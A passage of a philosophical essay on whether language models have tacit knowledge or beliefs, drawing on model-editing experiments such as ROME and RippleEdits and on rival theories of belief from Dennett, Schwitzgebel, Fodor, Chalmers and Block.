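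Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings get nearby points. Budding argues that nearness is enough, because it lets the model recognise similar inputs and process them similarly.

It seems right that the patterns needn't be identical, just as a vending machine still works if its coins vary slightly. But similar patterns can be processed in the same way without this being guaranteed, since a network could react very differently to two nearby points. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take the same path, and relies on indirect evidence from experiments that change a model's internal states.

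Some inputs also allow a simpler reply, because a typical language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, and the list is the same wherever the token occurs. Later layers adjust the list to the context. Two sentences that both contain the words "Eiffel Tower" therefore share a property at the input, although the words' positions may differ. Budding's weaker condition matters more when a sentence refers to the tower by another name.

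### Finding a fact and changing it

Budding's main evidence comes from the 2022 experiments by Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in early language models. They first looked for each fact using a method called causal tracing.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". Researchers record its activations and then corrupt them so that it no longer answers correctly. They then restore the original activations, a few at a time, to see which ones bring back "Paris". If restoring the activations at a certain layer brings the answer back, those activations carry something the model needs to produce it.

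Each layer of a language model has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which then processes the result for each word. Causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLPs work like a set of keys and values. The key is a pattern of activity that stands for the subject, such as "Space Needle", and the value is a pattern that carries properties of the subject, such as its location.

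If this is right, then changing the value that goes with the key should change the answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with rank-one model editing, or ROME. To make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, they found the key that the MLP receives at the last word of the subject, "Tower". Then they calculated a value that would make the model answer "Rome", and changed the MLP's weights so that the old key produced the new value.

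The change is "rank-one" because it is built from just two lists of numbers. Let W be the table of weights, t the tower's key and r the value that leads to "Rome". Before the edit, the key t produces the value Wt. In its simplest form, the edited table is

W′ = W + (r − Wt)tᵀ / (tᵀt)

Given any key k, the edited table produces

W′k = Wk + c(r − Wt), where c = (tᵀk) / (tᵀt)

For the tower's own key, c is 1 and the output is exactly r. For a key at right angles to the tower's, c is 0 and nothing changes. A key of the same length that points in nearly the same direction might have a c of 0.9 and would get nine-tenths of the change. ROME uses a refined version that also accounts for the keys the MLP usually receives, to disturb other facts less.

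An edit calculated for one sentence can therefore affect another only if the two produce similar keys. ROME's edits carried over to nearly all rewordings, so those rewordings must have produced keys similar to the original. The model mostly gave the same location as before for other things in Paris.

Budding points out that this is roughly what we should expect if the MLP contains a causal common factor. Changing a common factor should change every answer that depends on it and no others, just as losing the state for "Anna" removes the ten sentences about Anna and no others. If a model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one should not affect the others. Perfect systematicity would give 100 per cent on both measures, and the results fall short of that, so Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. One possible reason is that a single unit in a network often takes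 part in several unrelated processes, so editing it may disturb them all.

When an edit fails to spread, the model may still have a common factor that the edit missed. Meng and colleagues also edited the same model with other methods, and the edit made by constrained fine-tuning spread to only about half of the rewordings. The model either has a common factor for the tower's location or doesn't, so the difference in results must come from the methods.

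### Whether a successful edit shows where the fact was

In the replication by Hase and colleagues, edits did not work best where causal tracing located a fact, as we would expect them to if the method finds where a model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), they note that many researchers had checked their claims about location by editing the place they had found and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. A successful edit does not show that the place was necessary for the change, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence of location is stronger.

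Changing a system's internal state can change its behaviour without revealing what normally causes that behaviour. Similarly, if you pour red dye into a river, the water downstream turns red wherever you pour it, but you don't learn where the river's old colour came from.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make a stronger case by looking for the best possible edit at each location. They adapted methods for aligning whole models and applied them to small parts of a model's internal representations. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit gives "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

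These findings weaken claims about where a fact is stored more than they weaken the claim that a common factor exists. Davies doesn't require the common factor to be in one place, and Budding suggests it might extend over several layers. Neural networks often do similar work in more than one layer, so an edit at any of several points might change the answer.

A further problem for Budding's argument is that an edit might create a common factor that wasn't there before. Suppose a speaker has memorised a hundred separate sentences about the Eiffel Tower. If someone whispered "Rome" to her whenever she heard the tower's name, all her answers would change together, although she had no single memory of where the tower was. ROME might work in the same way, by adding a strong push towards "Rome" whenever the tower's key appears. The edit would then show that the model recognises the tower in many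 different sentences, but not that it had one mechanism for producing "Paris".

Causal tracing is better evidence on this point, because it restores the model's own activations and adds nothing new. To show a common factor, though, researchers would need to find that the same activations matter for many sentences about the tower. It would also help to remove the suspected factor and see whether the model then gets all of those sentences wrong, as in Evans's example of injury.

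### Whether an edit reaches facts that follow

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, about 5,000 edits with questions that test whether a change reaches such related facts. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods that change a model's weights got less than half of these effects right. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. This suggests that the models could often draw the right conclusion from a fact in the prompt, and that the failures came from how editing changed the weights.

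RippleEdits has six kinds of test, and *PropMEND* (2025) counts four of them as measures of how well an edit takes hold and spreads to related facts. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, alias tests use another name for the tower, such as "La Tour Eiffel". Logical generalisation tests cover facts that follow directly from the edit, so a list of landmarks in Rome should now include the tower. The two kinds of composition test need an extra step. The first adds a fact about the new answer, as when someone asks which country the tower is in. The second starts from a different subject, as when someone asks which city contains the most famous work of Gustave Eiffel's company.

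*SUIT* (2025) compares three methods of changing a model's weights, using 100 edits about well-known subjects. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once, and AlphaEdit and SUIT are newer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Aliases | Logical generalisation | Composition, new answer | Composition, different subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 13.1 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
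| AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| SUIT | 100.0 | 25.7 | 49.7 | 0.0 |

The perfect scores on aliases support Budding's weaker condition. The model seems to process different names for the same thing in the same way, at least by the time it reaches the edited layers. MEMIT's low scores may partly reflect edits that failed in the first place. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of MEMIT often failed to make the basic edit on this set, where most names are several tokens long.

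The same edits did much worse on what follows from the new fact. The zeros may be because a question about Gustave Eiffel's company doesn't mention the tower, so the model possibly works out which tower it is only in later layers, too late for the edit to have an effect. But all three methods may also have scored zero because few of the 100 edits had a usable question of this kind.

AlphaEdit and SUIT also did poorly on the test of whether other facts about the same subject stay the same, scoring 59.7 and 50.0 per cent respectively. For example, an edit that places the tower in Rome might also change the model's answer about its height.

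More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Among successful edits, LLaDA scored 33 per cent on logical generalisation and Dream scored 50 per cent, but these figures are based on only nine edited facts for LLaDA and eight for Dream.

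*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that its method, JNO, scored on average 9.4 per cent higher than the best rival on questions that require two, three or four steps of reasoning. Its relative advantage grew from 6.3 per cent on two-step questions to 15.8 per cent on four-step ones. The test used 200 cases and LLaMA3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. However, the researchers also gave every method the other changed facts in each chain of reasoning, so the results show that JNO is better at making several related changes fit together, but not whether a single change would spread to related facts.

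If an engineer has to change the tower's city and its country separately, the model may have stored them separately. Each could still have its own causal common factor. Since Davies defines systematicity relative to a pattern, a model could be systematic for questions about which city the tower is in but not for all the questions whose answers depend on its city. The editing results give some support to the narrower claim and very little to the broader one.

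The poor results on implied facts do not refute Budding, because tacit knowledge in Davies's sense doesn't have to support inferences. Evans thought it couldn't, since in his view tacit knowledge of a language shows only in speaking and understanding the language, and never combines with a person's other beliefs to produce new ones.

### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

If Evans was right about this, it is strange to call tacit knowledge "knowledge". Evans thought that such states differ in kind from ordinary beliefs and knowledge because a belief can serve many different projects. His example of the rat is meant to show this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies listed two more differences. People cannot consciously access what they tacitly know, and they may not have the concepts needed to state it. For example, a child can use noun phrases correctly without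 having the concept of a noun phrase.

In 1969 the American philosopher Thomas Nagel compared tacit knowledge with the unconscious beliefs that a patient discovers in psychoanalysis. He suggested that if a person can come to recognise a statement "from the inside" as something she believed all along, it makes sense to say that she already knew it. Stephen Stich replied that the real rules of grammar are too abstract and technical for speakers to recognise in this way. Nagel's test would also be hard to apply to a language model, because a chatbot's ready agreement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, is another output that we have to explain.

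Other philosophers, including Anthony Kenny and Michael Devitt, think that knowing a language is an ability, like knowing how to swim. We can describe what a swimmer does without supposing that she has the description in mind. On this view, a model could know how to answer questions about the tower without knowing that the tower is in Paris. That ability isn't what people usually mean when they say that a chatbot knows where the tower is. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue instead that knowing how to do something is always a case of knowing that something is so.

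*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge". Evans and Davies found good ways to choose between the many theories that fit a speaker equally well. But finding out which theory matches the causes of her speech does not show that she grasps it at all. The theory may have nothing to do with her reasons or with what she is justified in thinking.

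The same post reports a related complaint by Wright that the states matching a theory's axioms might be sensitive to the form of words but not to their meaning. A language model might likewise have a common factor that responds to the name "Eiffel Tower" without representing a tower. Alexander Miller answered Wright that a theory is a theory of meaning if we judge it by whether it yields the right meanings. That seems to justify describing the theory in terms of meaning, but a theorist could describe it that way even if the speaker, or the model, understood nothing.

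The objection to the word "knowledge" is stronger for grammar than for facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is. We expect someone who knows the tower's location to be able to use that fact to plan a holiday, but we don't expect a speaker's tacit rule for adjectives to help her do so. Researchers can test whether a model can use a stored fact in this way, and the fact could turn out to be much less isolated than a rule of grammar.

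Budding keeps the term "tacit knowledge" because Davies and some AI researchers already use it, and leaves open whether it justifies ascribing knowledge in any stronger sense. An engineer who wants to correct a wrong answer doesn't have to settle this question, because she needs to know only the causal structure. But on Davies's account, a mechanism that only completed sentences about the tower could make "the model tacitly knows that the tower is in Paris" true, even though that sounds like a claim about the whole model.

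## What different theories of belief require besides behaviour

Whether a system has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense depends on its internal causes. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary belief also depends on internal causes, partly because they disagree about how behaviour relates to belief.

Someone who seeks out company, talks easily to strangers and enjoys parties is an extravert, and there is nothing further to find out. Measles is different, because a rash and a fever are only evidence of a virus. A doctor who finds no virus will conclude that the patient has something else, however convincing the rash looked.

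On some theories, believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is like being an extravert, in that a system has the belief if it shows enough of the right behaviour. On others, it is like having measles. The behaviour is a symptom that makes the belief likely, but examining the system's internal workings could show that it doesn't have the belief. Two people could therefore agree about everything a language model would do and still disagree about whether it believes anything.

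### Interpretationism and the intentional stance

Dennett gave the best-known version of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up, assume that it will do what it was designed to do, or assume that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. The first two are little help against a chess computer, so we assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and work out what a sensible player would do next. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance, and he held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively with it is a believer.

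Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan an evening walk that ends at the Eiffel Tower. If we assume the assistant wants to help and believes the tower is in Paris, we can predict that it will suggest streets in Paris, give prices in euros and recommend a restaurant on the Left Bank. For an interpretationist, the assistant has the belief if predictions like these are consistently correct.

Critics object that this view makes belief too easy to have. We could correctly predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 17. Hornsby, for example, complains that Dennett puts people on a level with thermostats. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the view ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems in general.

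Interpretationists can reply that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat does not explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it covers, and how easily we can derive predictions from it. An explanation also has to compare well with its rivals. If we say that an apple falls because it wants to, we can predict very little, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. But if a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, that she will stop wanting it after several cups, and that she may want it again tomorrow.

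Attributing beliefs to the thermostat does badly by these standards. It lets us predict only that the heating will go on or off. Saying that a switch closes when the temperature falls below a setting is just as easy, and it also helps us predict what will happen if the switch sticks.

Dennett conceded more in his own reply, where he held that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people and that a thermostat has beliefs only in a minimal sense. Very little ties its states to heat, because an engineer could use much the same device to regulate the water level in a tank. If she gave it more ways to sense conditions in the room and to warm it, it would suit fewer other uses, and we would have a better reason to say that it had beliefs about the room's temperature.

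Language models differ from thermostats on either reply. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asking it to describe her. It might write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's training and weights explain this answer, but in practice nobody could work it out from them. If we assume that the model believes this about Lu, we can predict most of the answer immediately.

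Ascribing beliefs to a model can help us predict its answers even when it makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say her office is in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu constantly contradicted each other, ascribing beliefs about her would no longer help us predict anything. According to interpretationists, a model that was this inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs at all.

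An observer can also be wrong about which explanation is best. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, ascribing beliefs to it would explain its behaviour less well than describing it as a look-up table, because only the second explanation predicts its mistakes. Internal evidence can therefore matter indirectly to an interpretationist, since someone who reads ELIZA's program will find the better explanation much sooner than someone who only chats with it. But that explanation is still better because it predicts ELIZA's behaviour more accurately.

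Another worry is that an interpreter with enough freedom could find beliefs to fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder face a version of this problem when they infer a single degree of belief from a model's responses. If they let that number relate to the responses in any way, it could encode any behaviour. They therefore require, for example, that a higher degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease always makes the model more likely to recommend a test.

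Even with this restriction, the inferred number predicted the most capable models' other responses well, ranking cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did much worse for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. This supports ascribing beliefs to the capable models by interpretationist standards, at least in decisions that depend on one uncertain yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

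### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald also use language models' ability to coin names to argue that the models have beliefs. They start from the view that a language model is a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even though the copier has no thoughts about him, because the page has the right causal connection to an author who had such thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald think that even a model's new sentences could borrow their meaning in this way, because the words come from human texts and the model combines them in a way that is sensitive to what makes those texts intelligible.

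It is harder to see how a new name could borrow its reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state some true facts. ChatGPT wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have got this reference from the training data if nobody in that data had used it for him. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so both the names and the parts are new. Lederman and Mahowald infer from other studies that models can do this.

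On a standard theory, people introduce a new name by intending to use it for something. If models have intentions, and the beliefs and desires that go with them, the same theory covers "Marion Starlight". If they don't, the name's reference has to come from some person's intentions, and it isn't clear whose.

A language model's names might refer to things because of the people who gave feedback during posttraining, but models without that training seem able to coin names too. The names might instead refer because of the developers' intentions, as a thermometer's reading refers to a temperature because its maker meant it to. But one team could build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything. The user's intentions don't seem necessary either, since a random process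 could produce the same prompt.

Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate for what gives text its reference. On a simple version, text refers to whatever readers take it to refer to, but then marks the wind happened to blow into sand could refer to Shakespeare. A more careful version counts only text from which readers can gain knowledge. They object with the example of a frog that croaks only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but the croak would not be a word.

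The argument depends on the judgement that the new names refer to something. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues in the opposite direction. It holds that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have, so what they write is meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a compromise view that most of a model's text is meaningful but its new names are not. They claim only that the names should make us more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

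Their example has a weakness. Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the same day as Robespierre, so much of the description fits both men. If nothing about the model settled which man it had picked, the name "Starlight" may not have referred to either. An interpretationist could ask more questions about Starlight and see whether the answers consistently fit one man. Similarly, a model might make up the name "Old Lattice" for the Eiffel Tower. If its later answers described Old Lattice as a structure that opened in 1889, stands near the Seine and is taller than Notre-Dame, the best explanation might be that the model has beliefs about the tower and is using the new name to express them.

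### Dispositionalism

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, as a glass tends to break if dropped. Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of such tendencies. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes in this pattern tendencies to behave in certain ways, to have experiences such as surprise, and to enter other mental states such as new beliefs. For example, someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will say so if asked and will conclude that it is in France.

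These tendencies hold only when other things are equal. A person who wants to mislead a tourist will send him somewhere other than Paris. This doesn't count against her having the belief, because a believer who wanted to mislead him would do the same.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she is sociable, but her extraversion consists in how she acts and reacts. He defends the same view of belief with two imaginary cases. If an alien had all the tendencies of a person with a certain belief but a completely different internal structure, most of us would say it had the belief. If a second creature were built just like us but had none of those tendencies, and no excuse such as paralysis or playing a part, we would say it lacked the belief.

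Schwitzgebel also asks why we care about beliefs at all. Suppose we kept the word "belief" for creatures with our internal structure and said that an alien without it only "schmelieves" things. We would soon want a third word for what believers and schmelievers have in common. That word would be more useful, especially for strangers whose internal structure we don't know, and Schwitzgebel suspects its meaning is what we should have meant by "belief" all along.

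The argument is persuasive that belief doesn't require a particular internal structure. But the alien also has human experiences, and a language model may have none. For Schwitzgebel, a system with no experiences is at best a borderline believer, because it fits the pattern in its behaviour but not in its experiences, and both are important. On his theory, behaving as if the tower is in Paris is part of the belief, but it is only evidence of the experiences that make up the rest.

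Since people will want to describe what AI systems are likely to do without first settling whether they are conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces a second concept, belief*, which leaves experience out. By his conditions, a language model has a belief* that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if:

- it consistently says so, or something to the same effect, when someone asks directly;
- it often says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing;
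- it rarely denies the fact or what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know;
- it commonly draws straightforward conclusions from the fact and its other beliefs*, when these matter to what it is about to write;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives evidence that the fact is false.

Schwitzgebel says that the conditions are deliberately imprecise. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that the models of that time were too unreliable to have a belief* about this, but were probably stable enough to have one about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. His example shows how a system can fail the conditions, but not whether newer models would.

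Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk from "belief*" in practice. If a robot nurse left some pills in a drawer, returned to find them gone and asked whether anybody had moved them, it would be natural to say that the robot had believed the pills were there. If enough people talk this way, he thinks, "belief" will come to mean what "belief*" means now, and asking whether the robot really believes anything will seem like a philosopher's quibble.

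### Whether dispositions explain anything

In *Against Dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that dispositionalism explains too little. They argue that representationalist explanations of several psychological phenomena succeed where dispositionalist ones fail. The worry resembles Molière's joke about a student who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. If believing that the tower is in Paris is just being disposed to say "Paris", book trains to Paris and so on, then saying that someone booked the train because she had the belief seems empty.

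In reply to similar worries, Schwitzgebel argues that an explanation with "because" needn't cite a hidden internal cause. For example, saying that a glass broke because it was fragile is informative. He also argues that a theory of belief based on the structure of the human mind might tell us about humans or mammals, but it would exclude aliens and AI systems just for being built differently.

Fragility explains why this glass broke when a sturdier one would have survived, but not why the glass is fragile. Similarly, having a set of dispositions doesn't explain why they come and go together. Someone who learns that the tower is in Paris gains many dispositions at once, and she loses them all if she forgets it. A single stored representation that contributed to all of them would explain this, much as a common cause explained why Evans's speaker stopped understanding ten sentences at once.

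A dispositionalist can accept that a stored representation explains why someone has a belief but deny that the representation is the belief, just as an extravert's brain explains her sociability but isn't itself her sociability. The objection gives psychologists a good reason to study more than dispositions, but it doesn't show that belief is more than a pattern of dispositions.

### Representationalism

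Representationalists think that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content which plays the right causal role, so they treat behaviour as only a sign of belief. Fodor required the representation to cause behaviour in ways that match ordinary reasoning. For example, if a system represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris and wants to see the tower, those two states should tend to make it travel to Paris.

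Schwitzgebel thinks that this view assumes too much about how minds work. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he argues, among other things, that representationalists have trouble specifying which representations cause a given action. When a woman books a train to Paris to see the Eiffel Tower, the cause might be a representation that the tower is in Paris, or it might be two representations, one that the tower is in the capital of France and another that Paris is the capital. It would be odd if we couldn't tell whether she believed that the tower was in Paris until we knew which of these was the cause.

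Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models meet five conditions that philosophers have set for representation. Two are Fodor's. A third, which Millière and Buckner also list, is that an internal state must carry information about what it represents. Some philosophers also require that the structure of a system's representations mirror the structure of what they represent, or that a process like natural selection produced those representations.

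Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers trained a probe, which is a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. So the activations carried information about the board. But they might only have contained a record of the moves, from which the probe computed the board's state.

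To rule this out, the researchers intervened on the activations that the probe relied on, changing them as if a square had a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which suggests that the model itself uses the information. The researchers had also left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model did equally well on those games. However, Goldstein and Levinstein note that, according to later work, some of the model's success comes from a patchwork of rules of thumb.

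Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes that could read the approximate locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta had trained only on text. A similar probe might place the Eiffel Tower near Paris, which would be evidence that the model carries information about where the tower is. Researchers would still have to intervene on the activations to show that the model uses this information when someone asks about the tower.

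Goldstein and Levinstein find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they do not conclude that the models have beliefs, because they think nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. Representationalists such as Fodor require this too, since a representation that never combined with desires in guiding behaviour would not play the right role. On this view, a paralysed woman can still believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because her belief would guide her actions if she could move.

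### Whether language models are disposed to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model on its own can act even though it produces only text, because much human action takes place in text and a person who could only write would still have beliefs and desires. They mention a study by Mei and colleagues of bargaining games, including one in which a player proposes how to split some money and another player accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after it had played the role of the player who accepts or rejects. Coding agents provide richer evidence. They divide a goal into steps, write code, run tests and change their plan when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by what they believe about the code and what they want to achieve.

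Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. A coding agent gets its goals from its user's instructions and may start each session without memory of the last. Its behaviour may also come from competing influences, such as pretraining, posttraining and the prompt, with no clear order of priority.

The first two reasons seem weak. A courier gets most of her goals at work from her employer, but she still has beliefs about where the parcels are. People with severe amnesia have beliefs too, and developers can give an assistant a memory that lasts between sessions. A mixture of competing influences is a bigger problem, because it makes the system's behaviour harder to explain by any one set of beliefs and desires.

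This is close to the problem that Goldstein and Levinstein themselves consider potentially the most serious, that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so each might behave consistently even if they differ from one another. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This second reply needs particular care, because if we could explain every inconsistency as lying, no behaviour would ever count against the model having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models are.

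Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. A model's weights are fixed during a conversation, so what they store about the tower can't change. But if a user gives the model reliable reports that engineers have moved the tower to Rome, its activations and answers may well change. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that, by Helton's standard, the states that arise during a conversation could be beliefs even if the information in the weights is not.

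They leave the question of belief open, but expect representationalists to find it easier to answer than interpretationists will. Researchers have more limited behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but they can examine every weight and activation. As they learn what particular representations do, it should become clearer whether any of them plays the role of a belief.

The theories also lead to different verdicts about the assistant that says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but buys its user a ticket to Rome. An interpretationist would look for the beliefs and desires that best explain both actions, and might conclude that the assistant misread the request or that no belief about the tower explains its behaviour. A dispositionalist would call it an in-between case if the assistant often acted against what it said. A representationalist would ask whether any representation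 of the tower's location had guided the purchase.

| Theory | What is sufficient for the belief | What is only evidence | What would defeat the ascription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Ascribing the belief, with suitable desires, explains the system's behaviour well | Any single answer, and facts about internal workings | Widespread inconsistency, or a better rival explanation |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | A robust pattern of tendencies to behave, think and have experiences | Any single answer, and facts about internal workings | The absence, without an excuse, of much of the pattern |
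| Representationalism | An internal state that represents the tower as being in Paris and plays the right causal role | All behaviour, however varied | No such state, or one that does not guide reasoning and action |

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" for discussing what AI systems do without choosing between these theories. A system quasi-believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if its behaviour lets us interpret it as believing this, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Quasi-desires work the same way. If an assistant quasi-believes that the tower is in Paris and quasi-desires to help a user visit it, we can expect it to recommend Paris.

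Chalmers's definition of "quasi-belief" matches what an interpretationist means by "belief", but he offers it as the meaning of a new word, not as a theory of belief. An interpretationist will think that every quasi-belief is a belief. A representationalist can agree that a model has the quasi-belief but deny that it has the belief, or withhold judgement until someone has examined the model. The term therefore doesn't imply that language models have only quasi-beliefs, although people could easily misuse it that way.

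The claim that language models have quasi-beliefs is still substantive, because a critic could say that their behaviour is too unstable to interpret. Chalmers accepts that models may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where they are inconsistent, but he thinks enough of their behaviour is consistent to support many quasi-beliefs on other subjects. The location of the Eiffel Tower is presumably one subject on which most current models are consistent.

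Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the idea of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires applies too widely. He writes that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. But the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model doesn't feel to him like a matter of degree. He also thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief.

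Whether ELIZA has quasi-desires depends on what makes a scheme of interpretation appropriate. If Chalmers adopted Lederman and Mahowald's standards, ELIZA would have none, because another explanation predicts its behaviour better. With looser standards, even a thermostat might have a few quasi-beliefs. Ascribing quasi-beliefs to a thermostat would do less harm than ascribing beliefs to it, since nobody would have to conclude that it has a mind. But we would then learn very little about a system from being told that it has quasi-beliefs.

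Congdon's other point holds for the philosophical question, because a new word can't answer it. But many practical questions don't depend on the answer. A traveller who wants to know whether the assistant will send her to the right city only needs to know what it quasi-believes about the tower.

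## The argument that behaviour supports only claims about the whole system

Suppose an assistant tells its users where the Eiffel Tower is, plans walks that pass it and books trains to the right city. It seems natural to say on this evidence that the assistant knows the tower is in Paris. It seems rash to say, on the same evidence, that one particular mechanism inside the assistant stores the tower's location. The following argument tries to turn this contrast into a principle:

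1. Claims that a whole system knows or believes something answer to patterns in its behaviour.
2. Claims about the parts that explain its behaviour are claims about causal structure.
3. Systems with different causal structures can behave alike.
4. So behaviour can support claims about what a whole system knows or believes, but it can never establish claims about the parts.

Premise 2 is close to a definition, since explaining an answer by a system's parts means saying which internal processes caused it. Premise 3 is plausible because of cases like Quine's schoolboys, who learned from different grammars and sounded alike. But two systems might behave alike on every test anyone has run, or on every possible test. Budding's two networks are alike only on the tests already run, because an untried wording could reveal which one memorised its sentences. To justify the word "never" in its conclusion,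 the argument needs systems that behave alike on every possible test.

Premise 1 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the right behaviour is all there is to having a belief, as interpretationists think, or only that behaviour is good evidence of belief. Representationalists can accept the weaker claim, but they think a claim about what the whole system believes is partly a claim about its causal structure, so premises 2 and 3 also count against establishing it from behaviour. The contrast in the conclusion therefore depends on a theory that behaviour is enough for belief.

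### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known counterexample to such theories starts from a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), objects that judges are too easy to fool. Even the secretary of the man who wrote the chatbot ELIZA asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

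Block therefore gives his opponents a better definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than others. The definition avoids several familiar objections to behaviourism. A paralysed woman still has the capacity to reply, and so does someone who pretends to be stupid. It is also hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

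Block then describes a machine that does this. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which everything one side says makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then record the list on tape.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. The judge types another sentence, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

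If the judge asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the machine will say it is in Paris. It will also give sensible answers about how to get there from Lyon, or what would follow if engineers moved the tower to Rome. Block thinks the machine still has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers knew where the tower was, and the machine only finds a sentence that one of them wrote.

He compares it with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence that he is good at chess, because the grandmasters thought of every move.

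Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. He thinks only some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, and that it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours. On his view, Schwitzgebel's alien, which has all our tendencies but a different internal structure, could therefore be intelligent.

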